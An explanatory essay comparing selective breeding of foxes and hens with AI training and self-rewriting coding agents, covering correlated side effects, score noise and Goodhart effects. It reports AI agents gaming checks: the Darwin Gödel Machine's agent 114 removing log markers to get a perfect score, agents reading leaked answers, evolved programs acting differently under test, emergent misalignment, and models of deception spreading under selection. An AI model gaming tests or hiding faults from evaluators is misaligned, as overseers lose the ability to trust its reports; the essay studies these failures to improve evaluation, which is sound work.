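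While the breeder selects on trait $X$, a second trait $Y$ changes too if the two have a genetic correlation $r$, meaning that animals with genes for more of one tend to have genes for more (or less) of the other. This correlated response is

$$R_Y = i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r\,\sigma_Y,$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$. With an intensity of 1.4, a value of 0.7 for both $h_X$ and $h_Y$, and a genetic correlation of 0.3, the unselected trait shifts by

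$$1.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \approx 0.21$$

standard deviations per generation. After ten generations it has shifted by about 2, so the average animal has more of it than 98 percent of the original population had. (This assumes that the variation and the correlation stay the same, whereas long selection usually changes both.) The wanted trait has meanwhile risen by nearly 7 standard deviations, and a breeder who looks only at that trait will see nothing wrong.

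Better measurement doesn't reduce the side effect per unit of progress. If the breeder knew exactly what each animal could pass on, $h_X$ in the formula would become 1, and the unselected trait would shift by 0.29 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.21, but the selected trait would also change faster by the same factor.

### Why traits travel together

Genetic correlations have two main causes. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits that may seem unrelated. In linkage, two genes lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both or neither. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) describes a possible case of pleiotropy. Canadian fur farmers liked foxes with white markings, but when they mated two such foxes, some of the young held their heads askew.

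Breeders need to know whether two traits appear together because their genes are linked or because one gene causes both. Sexual reproduction reshuffles chromosomes and eventually separates linked genes, so a patient breeder can keep one without the other. If one gene causes both traits, the breeder has to find other genes that produce the wanted trait or counteract the unwanted one.

In a small population, chance can produce the same effect as either of these. If the tamest of a few founding animals happens to have white paws, white paws will spread with tameness for a while, even though the two traits are unrelated.

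### Belyaev's foxes

Darwin noticed that many domesticated species share features such as floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev suspected that these features came with tameness, which people would have wanted in any animal they kept. In 1959 he began an experiment in Siberia with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. His team scored how calmly each fox reacted to people. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that the team bred from the tamest 10 percent and selected for no other trait.

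Within six generations, some foxes licked the experimenters' hands, wagged their tails when people approached and whined when they left. In less than ten years, some had floppy ears and curly tails. By the fifteenth generation, the foxes' stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes. Dugatkin thinks these results proved Belyaev right and describes a possible mechanism. Early in an embryo's development, neural crest cells migrate to many parts of the body, where they help form glands, cartilage and the colouring of the coat. If selecting for tameness reduces the number of these cells, it could change all of these at once.

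Lord and colleagues traced the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, though Dugatkin describes them as practically wild. Farmers there had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century and had deliberately selected for white spots. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur-industry promoter holding a fox in his arms. Some of the Canadian foxes had floppy ears decades before Belyaev began.

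Lord and colleagues set three conditions for saying that selection for tameness produced a trait. The trait must appear, or quickly become more common, when selection begins. It must be more common in the selected population than in an unselected one. Within the selected population, tamer animals must be more likely to have it. None of the physical traits in the fox experiment met all three conditions. The table shows how common some of them were.

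| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White spots | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

White spots and curled tails were much more common in the selected foxes, but most of them had neither. Both populations descended from few animals, so chance could explain even large differences. Lord and colleagues found no data on whether the spotted foxes were tamer than the others. The researchers knew which traits Belyaev expected, and this could have influenced how they scored a fox with floppy ears.

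Other changes probably do result from tameness, but in a less surprising way. Chronic stress makes captive animals breed less, so a fox that isn't afraid of people may have a longer breeding season even if no gene affects both fear and reproduction.

*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their conditions for the syndrome too strict, because those conditions exclude features that nearly all domesticated animals share. *The domestication of the larynx* cites a similar experiment with wild-caught rats, in which selection for tameness again changed unselected aspects of behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry. However, Lord and colleagues report that in rats bred for tameness, the genes for white spots were not inherited together with reduced fear. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial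 morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found, in a small sample, that the skulls of wild and farmed foxes differed more than those of selected and unselected farmed foxes. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause.

The experiment shows clearly that selection can make foxes tame within a few generations and that their stress hormones fall too, but it is weak evidence that tameness brings floppy ears or white spots. If the founders happened to carry those traits, repeating the experiment with other foxes would produce different side effects.

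### Muir's hens

Experiments with laying hens give clearer evidence of a harmful side effect. Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death. A hen's genes therefore affect both her own egg production and that of her cage mates. Ellen and colleagues add the two effects together:

$$\text{total effect} = A_D + (n-1)\,A_S$$

$A_D$ is the effect of a hen's genes on her own output, $A_S$ is their effect on each cage mate's output, and $n$ is the number of hens in the cage. Suppose an aggressive hen's genes add 10 eggs to her own total but reduce each of her 11 cage mates' totals by 2. Their total effect is 10 − 22 = −12 eggs. A breeder who counts only her own eggs will choose her as a parent, and the next generation will lay fewer eggs. Similarly, when an experimenter selected individual flour beetles to increase the size of the population, the population shrank.

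The geneticist William Muir instead selected whole cages. He housed related hens together, left their beaks untrimmed and bred from the families with the best average. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 percent in five generations. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Much of this increase probably came from better survival, because the average includes hens that died early. By the end, hens in shared cages were no more likely to die than hens kept alone.

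Muir's line came from a commercial stock whose owners kept breeding it for productivity, judging hens in single-bird cages. About twenty years after taking the first sample from that stock, researchers took a second and compared three lines in cages of twelve hens.

| Line | How breeders selected it | Dead by 58 weeks of age |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No selection after the first sample | 54% |
| Muir's line | By the performance of whole cages | 20% |
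| Later commercial line | By the performance of hens housed alone | 89% |

The later commercial line laid the most eggs when hens lived alone, but Muir's line laid the most in cages of twelve. The commercial breeders had succeeded at what they measured, but they had counted eggs where a hen had no companions to peck, and a tendency to harm other hens had increased along with productivity.

Conditions in the test were harsher than on an ordinary farm, where farmers trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking. The control line's 54 percent shows that the original stock already had a serious problem. But further selecting individual birds made the problem worse, and selecting whole cages nearly removed it.

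Side effects can also be beneficial. Muir's line survived hot weather better than the other two lines, although nobody had selected for that. In a related experiment, Muir and colleagues used the same method to select two populations of quail for weight at 43 days, housing one population with half-siblings and the other at random. Selection increased weight about ten times as much in the birds housed with relatives, and 6.6 percent of them died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5 percent of the others. Among birds housed with relatives, a bird with aggressive genes mostly harmed relatives that shared those genes, which lowered its family's weights.

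Breeding for high output can damage a bird's health too. A modern hen lays about 310 eggs a year on 110 grams of feed a day. *The Impact of Probiotic Bacillus subtilis on Injurious Behavior in Laying Hens* warns that breeding chickens only for reproduction or growth can weaken their immune systems and make them more prone to metabolic disorders. The share of the damage that comes from breeding is harder to measure. For example, caged hens often have bones that break easily, but Muir and colleagues list this among the disadvantages of the cages.

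### What plays the part of genetic correlation in AI

A language model uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so training that changes those weights to improve one behaviour may change others as well.

A hypothetical model with two weights illustrates how this can happen. Its coding score rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first weight and by 4 for each unit increase in the second. Its candour score, measured on a separate scale, rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first weight and falls by 4 for each unit increase in the second. A gradient step that improves coding might raise the weights by 0.03 and 0.04. The coding score then changes by 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the candour score by 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10, even though no training example involved candour.

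For a small step, the general rule is

$$\Delta Y \approx \alpha\; g_X \cdot g_Y,$$

where $g_X$ and $g_Y$ are the lists of slopes for the two behaviours and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The angle between the two lists does the work of the genetic correlation. If it is a right angle, training on $X$ leaves $Y$ alone, and if it is wider, $Y$ gets worse. These changes happen between parent and child, so they belong to the second term of the Price equation. When a developer chooses among finished models, side effects come through the first term.

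The best-known harmful case is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, which the original model never did. Training on the same kind of code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so the flawed code alone did not cause the change. The training seems to have strengthened something more general, such as a willingness to harm the user, which affects many behaviours much as a pleiotropic gene affects many traits.

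The effects of training on good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. This produced broad improvements on several tests of alignment.

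Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with public models and their own training data. After 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B improved on subjects it hadn't trained on and on general tests of alignment. It also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Breeders face a similar limit, because a genetic correlation measured in one population may not hold in another.

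Traits can also pass between models through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Qureshi describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which a model taught to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect required both models to start from the same weights. Someone who chose the first model for its skill with numbers and trained a successor on its outputs could pass on its other preferences without seeing them in the data.

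### Copying, measuring and going back

A developer who copies a model's weights copies all its traits, as if every gene were on a single chromosome that never recombined. If the model was chosen for its coding ability, the copies also keep its conversational manner and its hidden faults. Merging models can separate traits to some extent, as sexual reproduction does.

Exact copying also passes on the parent's traits in full, so heritability is 1. In the worked example, the unselected trait would then shift by 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 standard deviations per generation, twice as fast as before. This could continue only while new variants kept appearing, because exact copying creates none.

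Repeated training doesn't necessarily make a side effect grow. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* describes experiments that gave models a trait and then fine-tuned them repeatedly. With one method, the trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials, and in most of the others it faded towards its original level. But these experiments didn't select the best models in each cycle. Selection could keep a trait from fading if the models that had it kept scoring better.

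Developers can examine a model more thoroughly than breeders can examine an animal. They can run a thousand copies of the same model through different tests, while a fox can't be copied and its behavior may vary from day to day. They can also compare a model with its parent in detail. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity on the first few words of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to a model's activity made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. This method can reveal what a model was trained on, but it doesn't identify everything the training changed.

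Measuring more traits lets a developer select against side effects, but doing so can slow progress on the wanted trait. In the worked example, if the breeder knew exactly what each animal could pass on, holding the second trait constant would multiply progress on the first by $\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.95$, a loss of only 5 percent. With ten such traits, each correlated with the wanted trait by 0.3 but not with one another, the factor would be $\sqrt{1 - 10 \times 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$, a loss of about two thirds. Developers can often avoid this trade-off by training on new examples that correct the side effect, whereas a breeder has to work with the variation the animals already have.

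Such corrections can hide a fault without removing it, as in the model trained on seafood recipes, which misbehaved only when a prompt mentioned the sea. Qureshi reports that giving a model a harmless explanation for the bad behaviour in its training data can have the same result. Test conditions matter as much as the number of tests. A developer who tests AI agents one at a time and then has them work in teams could miss the same kind of problem that the breeders missed when they tested each hen alone.

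A developer who notices a side effect may be able to return to an earlier saved version of the model, whereas Belyaev could not have brought back a fox from ten generations earlier. Going back is less useful if the oldest saved version already had the fault. It also gives up every later improvement, unless the developer can train or merge those improvements into the older model without reintroducing the fault.

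## Systems that come to fit the test and not the purpose

The theorem-proving models in the earlier example grew wordier as a side effect, although the proof checker was accurate. A different failure occurs when the measure is wrong. A candidate can then raise its score without improving in the way the breeder hoped, as the puzzle solver did by picking the longest option. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being good once people make it their target.

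### Luck in the score

In the mildest case, the only thing wrong with the score is noise. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus luck, both follow bell curves, and both vary equally. A candidate that scores two points above average will then, on average, be only one point above average in quality. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_n^2}\; s,$$

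where $s$ is the candidate's lead in score, $q$ is its lead in quality, and $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_n$ are the standard deviations of quality and noise. The fraction does the same job as heritability in the breeder's equation. Averaging two independent tests halves the variance of the noise, which raises the fraction from 1/2 to 2/3, so a two-point lead is worth 1.33 points of quality. With ten tests it is worth 1.82.

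Noise exaggerates progress but doesn't prevent it. If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 10 candidates will score about 2.2 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.1 points above average. For the top scorer among 1,000, those figures are 4.6 and 2.3. A breeder can detect this exaggeration by testing the winner again, because its luck in the first test won't carry over to the second.

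### Tricks that work every time

Retesting doesn't expose a trick that works every time, just as it didn't expose the inherited faults in the earlier example. Suppose a score measures quality exactly, except that one candidate in 500 has a trick that earns the maximum score regardless of the candidate's quality. The breeder selects the top scorer, choosing at random among ties.

| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one has the trick | Average quality of the winner (standard deviations above the mean) |
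|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 18% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0 |

Searching more candidates produces a better winner, up to a point. Beyond that, the winner has the highest score yet but usually earned it through a trick that exploits the test, and it is no better than a candidate picked at random. The turning point depends on how rare the trick is compared with real ability that earns the same score, so a breeder who doesn't know about the trick can't work out where that point is.

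### Programs that met the wrong criterion

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of unexpected results from people who evolve programs. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such results occur. But they think the field's most common kind of surprise is probably a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected.

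Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures jumped, but others were tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. The creatures with those scores were long poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

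GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, selects candidates by how many tests they pass. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with target files. After one candidate deleted the files, every candidate got a perfect score because of how the researchers had written the test.

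Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects every generation so that networks couldn't inherit the answer. But the best networks ignored almost everything they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

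### Programs that behaved differently in the test

Charles Ofria was studying how a population of self-copying programs adapts to high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

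The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal "playing dead" in front of a predator, but the programs had no concept of a test. The filter deleted programs that copied themselves quickly during the test, so the only fast programs left were those that happened to be slow during it.

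Ofria then used the same random mixture of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Programs could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them at random. A program that did a task half the time had an even chance of surviving the test, after which it could copy itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any program that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors.

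### Weeds that look like the crop

Farmers have selected weeds in a similar way for thousands of years. Farmers who weed by hand pull up the plants they recognise as weeds, so the weeds that look most like the crop are more likely to set seed. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives the example of a barnyard grass that resembles rice. False flax looks like flax, ripens at about the same time and has seeds of similar size, which makes it hard to remove in the field or after the harvest. Many weeds have also evolved resistance to herbicides, so changing the method of removal changed which traits helped weeds survive.

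A weed can resemble a crop only in part. *Quantitative Trait Locus and Haplotype Analyses of Wild and Crop-Mimic Traits* (Mispan, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) compared 14 stretches of the genome in weedy rice from the United States and in wild rice. On average, 30 percent of the versions found in the weedy rice were like those in a cultivated variety, compared with 7 percent in the wild rice, though both figures varied widely. The weeds had also kept characteristics of their wild ancestors. Weedy rice belongs to the same species as the crop, so it may have acquired some of the crop-like versions by interbreeding rather than evolving them independently.

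This kind of selection sometimes benefits the farmer. Rye and oats began as weeds among other cereals, came to resemble them, and eventually became crops themselves. If passing the test requires enough of the traits that people want, a successful imitator may itself be useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In a recent case from AI research, the candidates write their own mutations. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

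Their candidates are coding agents, each a Python program built around a language model. The model's weights never change. The surrounding code varies and passes to descendants, including the agent's instructions, its tools and the order in which it works. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The process then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
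2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which creates a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

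$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has none gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. This had a practical benefit. The ancestors of the best agent in the main run twice scored below their own parents, and a breeder who kept only improvements would have discarded that line.

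Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench uses real problems from open-source software, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. They also tried versions with parts of the design removed.

| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
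| Best agent from the full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best when the top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Best when the first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best when the system keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The evolved agents could replace a single passage in a file, make several attempts at a task and use a language model to pick the best attempt. These are sensible features that a human programmer might have added.

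The Polyglot figures come from 50 tasks that also guided the search, so luck probably inflates them. If 80 agents each had an even chance of solving each task, the luckiest would typically solve about two thirds of the 50. On the full benchmark, the first agent solved 14.2 percent and the best evolved agent 30.7 percent, a gain of 16.5 points rather than 24, so most of the improvement was real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on Polyglot was less adaptable, beating the first agent by only about one point when Zhang and colleagues gave both a different model.

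### A perfect score for a faulty agent

Zhang and colleagues then used the system to work on a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, they had the agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitated calls and a second point for using tools every time it called the model. Its final score was the average across the three tasks.

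Two agents stood out in 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented tool call from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still invented tool calls. The check missed them because the agent had stopped writing the markers the check looked for, although its instructions said to leave them alone.

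The edit looks harmless. It replaces the markers with a tidier record of each tool call, and a comment in the code describes it as a change of format. Nothing in the edit shows that the agent meant to defeat the check, but a breeder selecting by score would have preferred agent 114 to agent 96 whatever the reason for it. The false score was also easier to reach, since it took only two steps.

### Later self-rewriting agents

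Some of the successors change how the search chooses parents. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its own results and those of all its descendants, while Group-Evolving Agents combine improvements from different branches. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

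In the original system, people wrote the procedure for proposing improvements, and agents couldn't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code that agents may rewrite. Over five runs, the typical best agent correctly predicted 71 percent of conferences' decisions to accept or reject papers, on test papers not used in the search. A reviewer program designed by people got 63 percent. The first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so the rise from 0 to 71 percent overstates what the agents learned about judging papers.

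In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that do AI research. In eight days their system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-developed one on four benchmarks that had no influence on the search, including one in weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

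### Hiding the test and protecting the scorer

Concealing a test helps against agents that would otherwise look up the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents whose working folders still contained the results of earlier evaluations, where one agent read the expected answer. The cheating was discovered because the affected runs passed a faulty test case that no agent could pass honestly. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a setup that avoids this by adding the answers and grading tests only after the agent has finished. It reports no confirmed cheating, but the agents were also told not to look for answers, so the result doesn't show which precaution mattered.

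Hiding a test is less effective against selection. Ofria's programs had no information about the test they evolved to pass. Agent 114 appeared even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from their agents. They found such cases more often when the code was visible, so hiding it reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues also say that withholding the final test tasks prevents leaks but doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores used in training.

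*Evo-Bench* (2026) keeps its held-out test out of selection. It runs the test only after choosing the final version of an agent, and sends none of the results back to the model that improves the agents.

AIDE² selected agents on hidden scores and then checked them for reward hacking on a separate kind of task. The agents made small graphics-chip routines run faster in isolation, and Srikanth and colleagues put the routines into real training programs to see whether they were still faster there. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent for the last, compared with 39 percent for the human-designed one. This is encouraging, but there were only 38 cases, and the number with reward hacking fell from about 21 to 12. Srikanth and colleagues also can't say which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is that the final agent's requests for code all include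 a reminder that a hidden test will score the solution.

Some tricks are possible only because candidates can access the code or files used to score them. Agent 114 could remove the markers because they were in code it was allowed to edit, and GenProg's candidate could delete the target files. Evo-Bench tests a frozen copy of each agent in a fresh workspace, without the answers or the scoring information. This would stop both tricks, but not the empty list, which passed the test without any tampering with the scorer.

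The code of AIDE²'s final agent repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair also shows that an agent's code could change how scoring worked, and a less benign edit could have done the same.

### Changing the test

Randomizing the order of food and poison eliminated one trick, but random inputs only partly solved Ofria's problem. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) went further in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* by letting the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. One evaluator judges every agent for a period while challengers compete with it on a fixed set of examples with known answers. If a challenger does better, it replaces the current evaluator, and the system discards all scores that depended on the old one.

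On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of held-out tasks solved from 75.0 to 82.1 percent. The method also corrected a bias toward AI-written papers, which an AI reviewer evolved by an earlier method had accepted at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers accepted by a reviewer that had since been replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with 80 percent of the real decisions, somewhat fewer than the lenient reviewer did.

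It is less clear that the papers themselves improved. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of papers from the best evolved writer, up from 21.8 percent for a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer. But one of the four reviewers came from the same project, the strictest accepted only 5 percent, and no human reviewer read the papers. The writers may have evolved partly to produce what AI reviewers tend to accept.

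Evolving evaluators are still checked against fixed examples, which can also become less reliable as a test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that an AI judge tuned to match a small set of examples agreed with them much more than with examples in general.

### Measuring several things

A second measure can expose a trick that works on the first. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an agent that improved its score for finding defects by changing only its wording. Its precision, the share of reported defects that were real, did not change.

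*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolves coding agents to write programs that work and resist attack. Selecting only for working programs improved security very little, so the method scores the two goals separately, keeps agents that balance them differently, and finally chooses the agent whose lower score is highest. An agent that scores 70 percent on both goals would be chosen over one that scores 90 for function and 50 for security, although their averages are equal. The method beat earlier ones by more than 10 percent on both benchmarks, though Yu and colleagues also credit other parts of the design.

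If 70 percent of an agent's programs work and 70 percent are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, depending on whether the failures fall on the same tasks. Yu and colleagues report the combined figure for this reason. Extra measures also add little if the same trick raises all of them. GenProg's empty list would have passed ten more tests of whether the output was in order, but a single test that counted the numbers would have caught it.

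### Reading the changes

People often discover these failures by looking at what a candidate does or how it works. Krcah had to watch the creatures to see that they weren't jumping, and Zhang and colleagues had to look at agent 114's code. The archive helps because it records every agent's ancestry and edits. Since the model that proposed improvements could see the private tests, Zhang and colleagues also checked the logs and modifications for built-in answers before trusting the main results, and found none.

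Reading records takes time, so some developers automate part of it. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses*, a script flags suspicious records and other AI agents check them one by one. This covers far more material than a person could read, but it misses cheating that the script doesn't flag, such as an edit that looks like routine tidying.

Diagnosis also gets harder as changes accumulate. Srikanth and colleagues find their evolved agents complex and difficult to interpret, and can't tell which parts improve performance and which are leftovers. One leftover is a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck. When they replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed a choice. Agent 114 was easy to diagnose because its lineage contained only two edits, both in ordinary code. A fine-tuned model can differ from its parent in billions of weights, which nobody can check one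 by one.

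## Mathematical models of selection for deception

Suppose that one percent of the AI systems in a population mislead their evaluators, and that this earns them 10 percent more descendants than honest systems get. If the descendants inherit the habit, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. With $p_t$ as the deceptive share after $t$ generations,

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 1.1^{\,t}.$$

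After 25 generations, about 10 percent of the systems are deceptive. The share passes half in generation 49 and 99 percent in generation 97.

The size of a variant's advantage affects how quickly it spreads more than its starting share does. With a 10 percent advantage, a variant that begins at one in a million needs 145 generations to reach half the population, about three times as many as one that begins at one percent. Starting from one percent, a variant with a 1 percent advantage needs about 460 generations, and one with a 50 percent advantage needs 12.

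If evaluators delete a fraction $c$ of the deceptive systems each generation, the variant spreads only when $1.1 \times (1-c) > 1$, so catching one in eleven is enough to stop it. But, as with repeated filtering of training runs, this fails if systems escape detection because of a trait they pass on.

This calculation assumes that deception gives a constant advantage and that offspring resemble their parents. Two models from April 2026 use more complicated assumptions.

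### Harris's tree of programs

In Harris's model of self-designing AI systems, no line of programs ever returns to an earlier design, whereas a later mutation in DNA can undo an earlier one. The model therefore arranges all possible programs in a branching tree. The program at the root proposes successors, each with some probability, and these propose successors of their own. An accidental return to an old design is very unlikely because the number of different programs that fit in one terabyte has more than two trillion digits.

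Each generation has two steps. People give every program $m$ an amount of computing power $f_m$, which is its fitness. The program then turns this into successors, and a share $Q_{nm}$ of them are copies of program $n$. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, the next generation contains

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t).$$

People control $f$, but the program's own code determines $Q$.

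A program's own fitness doesn't settle how its line will do. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. After four generations B's line is already larger (3.4 units against 3), and the gap keeps widening. Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent,

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

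where $Z_n(s)$ is the size of program $n$'s line after $s$ generations. It is the factor by which the line grows per generation in the long run, here 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Because growth multiplies, bad generations count heavily. A line whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 0.25 has an exponent of 1, and it loses to a line that stays at 1.2.

A descendant's exponent can be lower than its parent's but never higher, because the parent's line includes the descendant's. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent drops below the root's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, which Harris describes as winnowing.

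In one of his examples, the root has fitness 1 and every program has two equally likely children, one fitter than itself and one less fit. A child's fitness differs from its parent's by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The worse of the first two children has fitness 0.5, and its descendants can never exceed 1, while the better one's descendants can approach 2. In the long run, every branch that has taken even one downward step dwindles away.

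### When fitness rises and when it doesn't

Selection doesn't guarantee improvement in this model. If every program proposes a single successor, and each successor is worse than the last, people have no better program to give their computing power to, and average fitness can fall to zero. A real developer would go back to an earlier version, but the model allows this only if programs also propose copies of themselves.

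Harris therefore adds a condition called $\eta$-locking. Every program must produce a locked copy with probability at least $\eta$. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If there is also an upper limit $f^*$ to the fitness that programs in the tree can reach, Harris proves that average fitness converges to $f^*$.

The proof is easier to follow with numbers. Let $f^*$ be 2 and $\eta$ be 0.1, and pick a threshold of 1.9:

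- Locked copies with fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 each generation, and their descendants stay in this group.
- Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9.
- Unlocked programs with fitness above 1.9 multiply by at most 2, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies that join the first group. That leaves at most 1.8.

Everything outside the first group grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation, so the first group takes over. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so nearly the whole population ends up arbitrarily close to 2. Almost all of it will also be locked copies, which design nothing new.

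A weaker condition, $\eta$-preservation, requires only that every program produces a successor as fit as itself with probability at least $\eta$. The long-run growth factor is then at least $\eta f^*$, which is only 0.2 in the example, and average fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

The theorem doesn't specify how long convergence takes. If a locked program with fitness 2 first appears as a billionth of a population growing 1.8-fold per generation, it needs about 197 generations to make up half of it. By comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs lasted 80 rounds.

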